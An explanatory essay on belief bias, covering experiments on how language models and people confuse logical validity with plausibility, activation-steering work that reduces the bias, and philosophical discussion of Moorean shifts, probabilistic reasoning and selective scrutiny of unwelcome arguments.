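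The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed and "incorrect" if it did not. On average, their accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when the labels agreed than when they conflicted. The gap ranged from 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to about 1 point for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two models did better on the conflict problems. The six models that judged more than 95 per cent of the syllogisms correctly had gaps of between 0.8 and 7.9 points. Newer models have superseded all 14, which date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to the models people use now.

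The gap is also a poor measure of belief bias in this experiment, because conclusions about blargs counted as unbelievable. As a result, 58 of the 76 valid syllogisms were conflict problems, but only 20 of the 84 invalid ones were. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would be right on 26 per cent of the conflict problems and 78 per cent of the others. Its gap would be 52 points, even though belief had no influence on its answers.

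The last column of this table gives the gap each model would have shown if believability had not affected its answers. It is a rough calculation from the percentages of valid and invalid syllogisms the model accepted.

| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Actual gap | Gap without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 2 | 46.9 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 9 | 31.6 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87 | 9 | 12.5 | 2 |
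| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 54 | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B called nearly everything incorrect, which is enough to explain most of its gap. Gemma 3 27B called far too many syllogisms correct. It probably had some belief bias despite its negative gap, since without any the gap should have been even more negative. Across all 14 models, a general readiness or reluctance to say "correct" accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points. The remaining 4 points may understate the effect of belief, because half of the syllogisms used invented words, such as "blargs", that nobody has beliefs about.

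Poddar and colleagues also scored the models on plausibility, but they did so by comparing the models' answers about validity with the believability labels, without asking the models to judge plausibility. A model that judged validity perfectly would match 82 of the 160 labels, or 51 per cent. The best models' score of about 52 per cent is therefore what good logic should produce, and it does not support the researchers' conclusion that these models struggle to judge plausibility.

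### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a more balanced set of problems and also looked inside the models. Their 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 possible pairs of premises and used related categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the syllogisms had true conclusions and half had false ones. The researchers tested ten models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Google's Gemma family. When two of the Qwen models had to answer immediately, they accepted these percentages as valid:

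| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100 | 97 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 61 | 61 |
| Invalid, believable | 33 | 9 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 2 | 3 |

Believability raised acceptance by an average of 35 points across valid and invalid arguments in the first model and 21 in the second, compared with 47 for people in the pooled 1983 figures. Belief usually matters more for invalid arguments in people, but it mattered more for valid ones in nine of these ten models and equally for both in the tenth. The models typically erred by rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions.

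For Qwen3-14B, d′ is about 3.3 for believable conclusions and 2.2 for unbelievable ones, so the model was worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable. This difference is not just an artifact of comparing percentages. The people tested in 1983 seemed to do better with unbelievable conclusions than with believable ones. The two studies used different syllogisms, which may explain some of the contrast.

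To find out where the bias came from, the researchers examined the models' activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, the activations. For each layer, the researchers recorded the activations just before the model answered "valid" or "invalid", then took the difference between the averages:

validity direction = average before "valid" − average before "invalid"

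They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, because they wanted to know what the model treated as valid. They found a plausibility direction the same way, by having the model judge whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true.

A direction calculated like this might have nothing to do with how the model reaches its answer. To test this, the researchers altered the activations while the model was working, a technique called steering. They added the validity direction when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". In the early layers this changed almost nothing, but in some late layers it reversed nearly every answer. Steering with the plausibility direction had the same effect on judgements of truth.

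They then measured how closely the two directions matched, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two Qwen models. For comparison, they also found directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

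The comparison shows that the two directions do not overlap merely because both tasks have two possible answers. It is less clear that the shared part concerns plausibility. "Valid" and "true" both express agreement with what the model has just read, so the directions could overlap partly because each includes a general tendency to say yes.

Steering a model by adding or subtracting the plausibility direction could also reverse its judgement of validity, and steering with the validity direction could reverse its judgement of whether a statement was true. In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than three-quarters of the answers at one or more layers. Models whose two directions were more similar also tended to show more belief bias. An increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of about 6 percentage points in the effect of belief, with a plausible range of 1 to 10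 points.

### Reducing the bias

If belief bias arises because a model represents validity and plausibility in similar ways, shifting its activations away from plausibility should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activations during the validity task, subtracted the average during the plausibility task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations at a single layer. The effect of belief fell from 35 points to 7 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 4 in Qwen3-14B.

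In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. Steering therefore made the model's errors depend less on belief but hardly reduced their number. For Qwen3-14B the paper reports a rise from 86.5 to 96.7 per cent, but it also gives 96.7 per cent as the same model's accuracy when reasoning step by step, so the figure may be a mistake. The researchers also picked the layer that gave the best results, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

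Valentino and colleagues published another steering method in 2026. They compared activations that led to correct answers with activations that led to belief-biased ones, and steered towards the first kind. Bertolazzi and colleagues accept that this works but object that it doesn't explain why the bias exists.

Users of a commercial chatbot cannot usually alter its activations, but they can ask it to reason step by step before answering. In the same experiments, this reduced the effect of belief to 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B and 1 point in Qwen3-14B, and accuracy rose to at least 89 per cent across the ten models. The validity and plausibility directions remained about as similar as before, so their similarity cannot fully explain the bias. The researchers say they don't know why written reasoning helps.

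The explanation of belief bias as fast and slow thinking is disputed even for people, and two systems can make similar mistakes for different reasons. A model's immediate answer therefore may not correspond to intuition, or its written steps to the effort that overrides it. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that models confuse validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises, so the text contains few valid arguments for false conclusions. If they are right, the models' bias comes from their training text, whereas most explanations of the human bias appeal to how people search for counterexamples, run out of working memory or set a threshold.

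Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) traced which parts of a model produce the conclusion of a syllogism. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), they found that one set of components suppresses the category that the premises share and passes on the information needed for the conclusion, while other components add beliefs about the world. This suggests that the model has some components that process logical form, but that belief interferes with their output.

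### A competition to separate form from content

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, made this problem one of its tasks for 2026. Teams had to build systems that judged an argument's validity regardless of its plausibility, in English and 11 other languages. One training example had the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal, which is true but does not follow from the premises.

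At least nine teams judged every English syllogism correctly, according to the leaderboard in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026). The ITLC team converted each syllogism to a standard form and had an ordinary computer program check it. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score by extracting the form of each argument and looking it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. In both systems, the final judgement came from a procedure that doesn't use the argument's content, so a perfect score doesn't mean that a language model reasoned perfectly.

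Other teams changed the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on syllogisms in which placeholders replaced the real subjects, and it reached 96 per cent accuracy (*dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*).

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, measured how much a theorem prover helps a language model judge syllogisms. On their practice problems, a small Qwen model that judged the syllogisms directly was right 84 per cent of the time. When the model only translated them into logical notation and the prover checked their validity, accuracy rose to 96 per cent and the competition's measure of bias fell from 14.7 to 2.3. But when the model judged the translated formulas itself, accuracy was 79 per cent and the bias was 20.2. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so the translation had not hidden what the arguments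 were about.

The competition's ranking was less reliable than its decimals suggest. The English test had 191 syllogisms, about 48 for each combination of validity and plausibility, so one or two chance errors could look like bias. Kartáč and colleagues calculate the average bias score of a system that has no bias and is right with probability *a* on each of *N* problems per combination:

expected score ≈ 200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ π*N*)

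For a system that is right 98 per cent of the time, this gives about 2.3, which cuts its overall mark to less than half that of a perfect system. Only four entries in the English contest had bias scores too high to be explained by chance. The measure also counts any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so it penalises a general reluctance to call arguments valid as well as belief bias.

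Some of the official answers in the training data were wrong too. One syllogism's premises were that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and its conclusion was that no birds can fly. The data labeled this syllogism invalid, although it has the same form as the argument about whales. Mistakes like this caused 10 of the 21 errors that the researchers' system appeared to make on the practice problems.

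### Beyond short syllogisms

Another part of the competition added irrelevant premises, because arguments in ordinary prose contain irrelevant material. In practice runs by Kartáč and colleagues, this hardly affected the small model's accuracy when it judged validity directly (83 per cent instead of 84). The model was much worse at identifying which premises the conclusion depended on, scoring 64 out of 100. The system with the theorem prover, which dropped each premise in turn to see whether the proof still worked, scored 88.

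Content also affects reasoning about obligation and permission. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was right on 94 per cent of inferences that agreed with common sense and 72 per cent of those that contradicted it, with premises such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". The paper reports 76 and 88 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4, but those two numbers are probably swapped, because the other models' scores imply that 220 problems contradicted common sense, and no whole number of correct answers out of 220 gives 88.0 per cent.

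Even these inferences are one or two sentences long. Assessing an essay, for example on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, also requires a model to pick out the argument and detect when a word changes its meaning. High accuracy on syllogisms is no evidence that a model can do this. A theorem prover can't do it either, because it checks only the formulas it receives. An implausible conclusion could still lead the model to misinterpret the writer when translating the essay into formulas.

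## When an implausible conclusion is a reason to reject an argument

Someone who finds a conclusion incredible may decide that it doesn't follow from the premises. This is belief bias if they have no other reason to think so. They may instead doubt a premise, which is called a Moorean shift. The shift works only if the argument is valid, because only then does a false conclusion guarantee that a premise is false.

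### Why the shift needs a valid argument

A false conclusion shows that a premise is false only if the argument is valid, meaning that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. The argument "All dogs are mammals, and all cats are mammals, so all cats are dogs" is invalid, since both premises are true and the conclusion is false. A reader who thought it was valid, and who knows that cats are not dogs, could wrongly decide that one of the premises must be false, for example that some cats are not mammals.

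A student who makes the opposite mistake and calls the whale argument invalid loses a chance to correct a false belief. The student may know that whales do not walk, but will see no reason to doubt either premise if the conclusion doesn't seem to follow from them.

What a reader can infer from a false conclusion depends on what else they know about the argument:

| What else the reader knows | What they can infer |
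|---|---|
| Nothing | The argument is unsound |
| The argument is valid | At least one premise is false |
| All the premises are true | The argument is invalid |

People who show belief bias go straight from a false conclusion to invalidity, without the knowledge about the premises that this step needs.

Moore treated the truth of the premises and the quality of the inference as separate matters. In his best-known argument against scepticism, he held up his hands, said "Here is one hand, and here is another", and concluded that two human hands existed at that moment. Moore (1962) held that this argument was a proof only if the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew that the premise was true, and the conclusion followed from it. He maintained that it met all three conditions.

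### Comparing the premises with the denial of the conclusion

In *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, Lycan explains the shift using the philosopher McTaggart's claim that time is unreal. If time is unreal, nothing happens before anything else, so Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. Even if the argument for this is valid, it shows only that nobody can consistently accept all its premises and deny its conclusion. A reader can still consistently deny the conclusion by rejecting a premise, so Lycan calls a deductive proof no more than "an invitation to compare plausibility". One of McTaggart's premises is an abstract claim about what kind of property being past or future is. Lycan thinks Moore's memory of having breakfast first is easily more plausible than that premise.

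In *Philosophical Studies*, Moore (1922) held up a finger and said that any argument against his knowing it was a finger would rest on some premise "beyond comparison, less certain" than the claim it attacked. He later used the same reasoning against Bertrand Russell's scepticism, which he traced to four assumptions. Moore thought three of them were true, but he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than he was of any single assumption, "let alone all four".

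An argument supports its conclusion only if all its premises are true, but Lycan asks which single claim is the least plausible among the premises and the denial of the conclusion. This can give the wrong answer when there are many premises. Suppose an argument has ten independent premises, each with a credence of 0.9, and the denial of its conclusion has a credence of 0.8. The denial is the least plausible of the eleven claims, so Lycan's question suggests giving it up. But the probability that all ten premises are true is only about 0.35, so the reader has better reason to think that at least one of them is false. The problem doesn't arise in Lycan's own examples, where a single premise is already much less plausible than the common-sense claim against it.

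Lycan also says that Moore did not need to know exactly what the premises were, because they could not all be true. This holds for arguments that everyone agrees are valid. A person who has not seen the premises cannot have checked the reasoning, so they can infer from a false conclusion only that the argument is unsound.

### Adams's rule

The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how uncertainty passes from premises to conclusions. If the improbability of a claim is 1 minus its probability, then in a valid argument the improbability of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the improbabilities of the premises:

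1 − P(conclusion) ≤ [1 − P(premise 1)] + [1 − P(premise 2)] + …

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the probability that the conclusion is false is never more than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

If three premises each have a probability of 0.9, their improbabilities of 0.1 add up to 0.3, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.7. The rule does not require the premises to be independent. If they were, all three would be true with a probability of 0.73. In the worst case, no two premises are ever false together, and the probability that all three are true falls to 0.7. The conclusion may still be more probable than that, because it can be true for reasons unrelated to the argument.

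In 1975 Adams and Levine examined when a conclusion can be as uncertain as the rule allows. If the conclusion depends on every premise, its improbability can equal the sum of the premises' improbabilities. Once that sum reaches 1, as it does with ten premises that each have a probability of 0.9, the conclusion can have a probability of 0. Adams and Levine point out that people who reason from many uncertain premises can protect themselves through redundancy, meaning that the conclusion does not depend on all of the premises.

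Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that each of three neighbours is at home. The conclusion that all three are at home depends on every premise, so its probability could be as low as 0.7. The conclusion that at least two are at home is false only if two or more premises are false. The premises' probabilities of being false add up to 0.3, and any case with two or more false premises counts at least twice towards that total. The conclusion therefore has at most a 0.15 chance of being false, and its probability is at least 0.85.

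Now take a reader who gives each of three premises a credence of 0.9, agrees that the argument is valid, and gives the conclusion a credence of 0.05. The conclusion's improbability is 0.95, but the premises allow only 0.3. Something has to change, and there are several ways to satisfy the rule:

| | Each premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting credences (incoherent) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Keep the premises | 0.90 | at least 0.70 |
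| Keep the conclusion | at most 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Change both | 0.80 | at least 0.40 |

The reader could also keep two premises at 0.9 and lower the third to 0.25. All these revisions are coherent, and Adams's rule gives no reason to prefer one over another.

One simple compromise is to treat the four starting credences as independent, rule out the case where all the premises are true and the conclusion is false, since that cannot happen in a valid argument, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The credence in each premise then falls to about 0.67, and the credence in the conclusion rises to about 0.16. The reader still rejects the conclusion but now thinks it three times as likely as before. The exact numbers depend on assuming independence, which is often false because people's opinions about a conclusion and its premises tend to come from the same experience. Still, a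 reader who finds the premises of a valid argument plausible will usually have some reason to take its conclusion more seriously.

### What can settle the choice

The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) distinguishes what a set of claims implies from what a person should come to believe. *Modus ponens* has no exceptions as a principle of logic. But people who believe "if P, then Q" and P do not always have to accept Q, because sometimes they should give up one of those beliefs instead. In *Change in View* (1986), Harman therefore holds only that when someone's beliefs immediately imply a claim, this "can be a reason" to believe the claim, though other reasons can outweigh it.

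Harman, Bienkowski, Salem and Pratt argue that people revising their beliefs have to balance the amount of change against the gain in explanatory coherence, which is roughly how well their beliefs explain and support one another. For example, someone who stops believing that all mammals walk loses very little, whereas someone who starts believing that whales walk has to explain how they do it without legs and why nobody has seen it. They add that counting beliefs will not settle such choices. Even if people measure both sides by counting, no general rule can require them to change no more beliefs than the number of new connections they gain.

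Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when a person may remain unconvinced by an argument in which they can find no flaw, and when doing so is dogmatic. He starts from David Lewis's idea of a Moorean fact, which people know better than they know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Kelly recommends keeping judgements about particular cases and giving up general principles that conflict with them. This advice applies to the whale argument, since whales are a counterexample to a generalisation about mammals.

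The advice has exceptions. A straight stick looks bent in water, but people rightly trust general principles about light over the particular judgement that the stick is bent. Susanna Rinard argues in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* against both Kelly's preference for particular cases and the Moorean view that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also thinks that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails, though his title suggests that sceptics will rarely win.

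Even Lycan does not think common sense is safe from every argument. It was once common sense that the earth was flat and did not move, and evidence from exploration and astronomy overturned this. He objects to philosophical premises because nobody offers evidence for them. He also thinks a claim can defeat such a premise only if it concerns something that somebody noticed at a particular time and place, such as having had breakfast, and if hardly anyone would deny the general claim behind it. Many conclusions that people call absurd in ordinary disputes are predictions or moral claims, and their denials fall far short of this standard.

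It also matters whether the argument casts doubt on the reader's grounds for denying the conclusion. The philosopher Barry Stroud, whom Lycan discusses, imagines an apprentice detective investigating the murder of a duke. The duke's secretary gives the apprentice a list of everybody in the house, and he shows that the butler is the only person on it who could have committed the murder. The master detective objects that somebody may have been missing from the list. The apprentice can't reply that he knows the butler did it and so the detective must be wrong, because the objection is to his grounds for thinking the butler did it. Stroud thinks Moore made the same mistake in his reply to the sceptic.

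Lycan answers that the apprentice was careless to trust a list from a man who was himself a suspect, whereas Moore was not careless in believing that he had hands. This is a fair defence of Moore, but Stroud's example still shows how a shift can go wrong. If an argument gives readers good grounds to think that their sense of what is plausible is unreliable on some subject, they cannot answer it just by consulting that sense again.

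### When the flaw may be in the reasoning

So far the reader has been sure that the argument is valid. In practice people make mistakes in checking arguments, and sometimes a false conclusion is the best evidence that they have missed something. A well-known trick "proves" that 2 = 1. Let *a* and *b* both be 1. Then:

- *a*² = *ab*
- *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*²
- (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*)
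- *a* + *b* = *b*
- 2 = 1

The mistake is in the step to the fourth line, which divides both sides by *a* − *b*. That is zero, so the division is undefined. But a reader can rightly infer from the false conclusion that the reasoning contains a mistake, even before finding it. The starting point only assigns values to two letters, so it cannot be the source of the error.

Most arguments are less clear-cut, because the reader is not certain of either the premises or the reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks it 0.9 likely that the premises are all true, and gives the conclusion a probability of 0.05 unless the argument guarantees it. The reader then learns from another source that the conclusion is false. How much this should reduce their confidence in the argument's validity depends on how likely a false conclusion was in each case:

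- If the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only if a premise is false, which has a probability of 0.1. Nothing then guarantees the conclusion, so it is false with a probability of 0.95. Multiplying these gives 0.095.
- If the argument is invalid, nothing guarantees the conclusion whether or not the premises are true, so it is false with a probability of 0.95.

A false conclusion is therefore ten times as likely if the argument is invalid. By Bayes' rule, the reader should divide the odds that the argument is valid by ten. A reader who began with a credence of 0.5 had odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 10, or a credence of about 0.09. A reader who began at 0.99 had odds of 99 to 1, which become 9.9 to 1, or about 0.91. In general:

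odds of validity afterwards = odds of validity before × (1 − probability that all the premises are true)

The 0.05 has dropped out because it affects both cases equally. Once the reader knows that the conclusion is false, how implausible it seemed beforehand no longer matters, but how sure they were of the premises does. If the premises had been only 0.5 likely to be all true, the odds of validity would only have halved, and a credence in validity of 0.5 would have fallen to 0.33.

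The same calculation gives the reader's new credence that all the premises are true, which was 0.9 at the start:

| Credence in validity before | Credence in validity after | Credence that all the premises are true after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

A reader who has checked the reasoning thoroughly should blame an implausible conclusion on the premises, as in an ordinary Moorean shift. A reader who was unsure whether the conclusion followed should mostly blame the reasoning, and can remain fairly confident in the premises.

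These results assume that the truth of the premises is independent of the argument's validity, but a careless writer may get both wrong. They also assume that the conclusion has a probability of 0.05 whenever the argument doesn't guarantee it, so the premises of an invalid argument give it no support, but many invalid arguments do give some. If true premises raised the conclusion's probability to 0.5 even in an invalid argument, a false conclusion would be only about six times as likely when the argument is invalid as when it is valid, and the credences in validity of 0.5 and 0.99 would fall to about 0.15 and 0.95.

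The calculation also assumes that the reader learns for certain that the conclusion is false, as anyone can with 2 = 1. If the other source instead leaves them with a credence of 0.05 in the conclusion, their credence in validity falls from 0.5 to about 0.13. Finally, the calculation assumes that a person can be unsure whether an argument is valid. Standard probability theory rules this out by giving every logical truth a probability of 1, so the calculation describes people who know they can make mistakes in logic.

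### Why this does not excuse the laboratory error

A false conclusion counts against the reasoning only to the extent that the reader is confident in the premises. Someone who calls the whale argument invalid therefore cannot defend that judgement by claiming to treat the false conclusion as a sign of a hidden flaw, because almost everybody knows that not all mammals walk. If the probability that both premises are true is 0.01, the odds of validity fall by only 1 per cent under the formula.

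This defence also doesn't account for the instruction to suppose that the premises are true. If all mammals walk and whales are mammals, then whales walk, and a participant who objects that whales don't walk has stopped supposing that the premises are true. The proof that 2 = 1 is different because its starting point is actually true.

Experimenters also cross believability with validity, so an unbelievable conclusion should not change the odds that an argument is valid. Participants usually don't know this, and some may rely on a habit that works well outside the experiment, where arguments for absurd conclusions may often contain mistakes. That could explain their errors, but their answers are still incorrect.

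The excuse is weakest for the more common mistake in the 1983 study, accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Suppose the conclusion has a probability of 0.95 unless the argument guarantees it, the premises are again 0.9 likely to be all true, and the reader learns that the conclusion is true. The conclusion would be true with a probability of 0.995 if the argument were valid and 0.95 if it were not, so a reader whose credence in validity was 0.5 should raise it only to about 0.51. Knowing that roses are flowers is therefore almost no evidence that the argument about roses is valid.

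### Tests for a reader

A reader who finds a conclusion implausible can first replace the argument's subjects with letters or unfamiliar words, keep words such as "all", "some" and "if", and ask whether the conclusion seems to follow. If the argument seems invalid when it is about whales but valid when it is about "pennes", the reader's beliefs have affected the judgement, because the form is the same in both versions. Readers should also do this with conclusions they like, or they will find flaws only in arguments they wanted to reject.

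The neutral version can mislead too. Many people accept the form of the roses argument even when they have no beliefs about the subject, so the reader still has to look for a counterexample. Replacing words with letters can also hide a change of meaning. For example, someone might argue that all feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark. If a single letter stands for "light", the form is valid. But crows have dark feathers, so the reader should recheck the wording. "Light" refers to weight in the first premise and colour in the second. With a different letter for each meaning, the argument is clearly invalid.

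If the argument is valid, a reader who rejects the conclusion has to doubt a premise. To test whether that doubt is serious, the reader can write down a credence in each premise before looking at the conclusion, then use Adams's rule to see how far those credences would have to fall for the conclusion to be as improbable as it seems. The lower credences should also apply in other arguments, because someone who doubts a premise only when it leads to an unwelcome conclusion has not really revised their opinion of it. For example, someone who gives up "all mammals walk" to avoid a conclusion about whales cannot rely on it the next day in an argument about bats.

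Finally, the reader should check whether they have counted the implausibility of the conclusion twice, first as a bias in their starting credence and again as evidence. Suppose their credence that the argument is valid would be 0.9 if its content were neutral, but is only 0.5 because the conclusion looks absurd. If they then learn that the conclusion is false and divide the odds by ten, they end at 0.09 instead of 0.47.

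A reader can also count the same false conclusion fully against both the reasoning and the premises. In the table above, a credence in validity of 0.09 goes with a credence of 0.82 that the premises are all true, and 0.91 goes with 0.08. Someone who says that the argument is almost certainly invalid and that its premises are almost certainly false needs further evidence against the reasoning or the premises.

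The same mistake can make the conclusion seem less likely than it should. A reader who starts with a credence of 0.05 in a conclusion may reject a premise for that reason alone, then treat the argument's failure as new evidence against the conclusion. But the reader doubted the premise only because of that low credence, so the doubt is no reason to lower the credence further.

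## Whether it is rational to check unwelcome arguments harder

A reader's opinion of a conclusion can also affect how hard they look for flaws in the argument for it. Checking unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones is called selective scrutiny. For example, someone might check an argument because its conclusion seems wrong, then notice that a word changes its meaning halfway through. The implausible conclusion prompted the search, but they reject the argument because of the flaw. Selective scrutiny explains the syllogism experiments poorly, but it could still be a sensible way to use limited time.

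### How people judge evidence for and against their views

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 students and picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. These 48 Stanford undergraduates read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side always had the better method.

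The students first saw a summary of a study's results, then its details, some criticisms and the replies to them. They rated each study from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the averages:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
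| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Each group preferred the study that agreed with it, although opponents were lukewarm even about theirs. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it, a pattern psychologists call polarization. When they had read only a study's summary, however, both groups reported moving towards its result. Supporters did not say that the study finding no deterrence had left them more in favour of the death penalty until they had read the details and criticisms.

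This fits the idea that people use criticisms selectively. It is weaker evidence that they search for them selectively, because the students received criticisms of both studies ready-made.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found a similar bias in the ratings. The self-reported changes went in the same directions as in 1979 but were larger, at about 2.6 points for supporters and 3.1 for opponents. But Guess and Coppock doubt that the evidence polarized anyone, because the 1979 experiment had no control group. In their own larger experiment, they randomly assigned people to read different mixtures of studies for and against deterrence, and measured beliefs before and after on a seven-point scale. People moved towards the evidence whichever side they had started on. Among people with moderate views, each study in favour raised belief in deterrence by about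 0.25 points and each study against lowered it by 0.24. Among the 121 conservatives, each study against lowered it by half a point.

Other follow-up studies had similar results. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found that people rated essays on two controversial issues with substantial bias and reported that their own attitudes had polarized. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, say that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent. So the bias in rating evidence is well established, but the claim that mixed evidence usually polarizes people is not. People can rate a study poorly and still be persuaded by it a little.

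Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced graduate students in the sciences also judged research reports to be of higher quality when the results agreed with their beliefs. According to a blog post about the paper, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics for his second study, and 38 and 30 per cent replied, respectively. They assessed an invented telepathy experiment whose results were either positive or negative and whose methods were either good or bad, for example in how well they separated the sender from the receiver.

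Both the sceptics and the parapsychologists gave higher ratings when the results suited them. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < .10). In their written comments, the sceptics criticised the good version less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists were equally critical of both.

Peer review can have the same problem. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their views.

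### When a conflict is a reason for suspicion

Lord and colleagues thought people can reasonably trust a study more when it agrees with a well-supported belief, so their students were not necessarily unreasonable. For example, a physicist whose new instrument gives half the accepted speed of light should suspect the instrument. The researchers thought people go wrong when they hold the belief more firmly than the evidence warrants.

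Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, rejects this defence. If people discount whatever conflicts with what they already believe, their final opinion depends on which evidence they happened to meet first. Suppose two equally reliable experts disagree, and someone believes the first one they consult and then discounts the second. That person would have reached the opposite view by consulting the experts in the other order. Kelly thinks the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe.

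Kelly's objection doesn't rule out all suspicion of surprising evidence. Suppose each expert is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and the listener starts with a credence of 0.5 in the claim. After the first expert endorses it, the listener's credence is 0.9. When the second expert denies it, the listener should think him much more likely to be wrong than the usual 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability is:

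(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

But the first expert is now also 50 per cent likely to be wrong, so the listener ends with a credence of 0.5, regardless of the order in which they heard the experts. The mistake is to count the conflict against only the second expert. The physicist doesn't make this mistake, because the accepted speed of light rests on many measurements and one conflicting result can barely reduce confidence in them.

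### Kelly's defence of closer scrutiny

Kelly's own defence concerns the effort spent checking an argument. He imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo* who doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, and he doesn't look for it. Kelly calls this dogmatism, though he allows exceptions. For instance, Zeno's contemporaries could reasonably reject his proofs that nothing moves, even if they didn't know where the proofs went wrong.

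In the other version, Cebes suspects a flaw, examines the argument more closely than usual, and finds a subtle equivocation that he would otherwise have missed. His disbelief explains why he found the equivocation, but his reason for rejecting the argument is the equivocation itself. Someone who longed for immortality could have found the same flaw and would have had just as good a reason to reject the argument.

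People also check unwelcome evidence harder. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A believer in deterrence already has an explanation and stops there, while a disbeliever looks for another and may find a good one. How strongly the figures support deterrence depends partly on what other explanations a person knows of, so the disbeliever can reasonably give them less weight.

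Nobody can examine everything, and Kelly treats how much effort to put into an argument as a practical question. The answer may depend on whether the reader has a plane to catch, but how confident the reader should be normally does not. He also compares selective scrutiny to science, where researchers put far more effort into results that their accepted theory cannot explain than into finding new explanations for results it already explains, and few people think this makes science irrational.

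The comparison is inexact because a mature theory has usually survived attempts by rival scientists to refute it, and other people have an incentive to check what its supporters neglect. An individual's political opinions may never have been tested this way.

The problem of order also returns, because a person's early beliefs determine which later evidence they examine. Kelly replies that people who met the same data in a different order may end up with different total evidence, since they have thought of different explanations and noticed different flaws, and so can reasonably disagree. But he accepts that anyone who knows about the tendency should correct for it. He compares them to someone whose only news of a man called Leopold comes from an informant who passes on everything bad and holds back everything good. A listener who doesn't know this may reasonably think badly of Leopold, but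 one who finds out has to revise that opinion.

Kelly would apply the correction especially to views that people picked up early and have held ever since. Their present reasons for these views may be much better than their original ones but still be a skewed selection.

### Objections to the defence

*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) argues that Kelly judges selective scrutiny favourably because he compares it with dogmatism. Almost any way of examining evidence looks good compared with refusing to examine it. A harder test is to compare selective scrutiny with the practice of a reader who spends the same effort on both sides.

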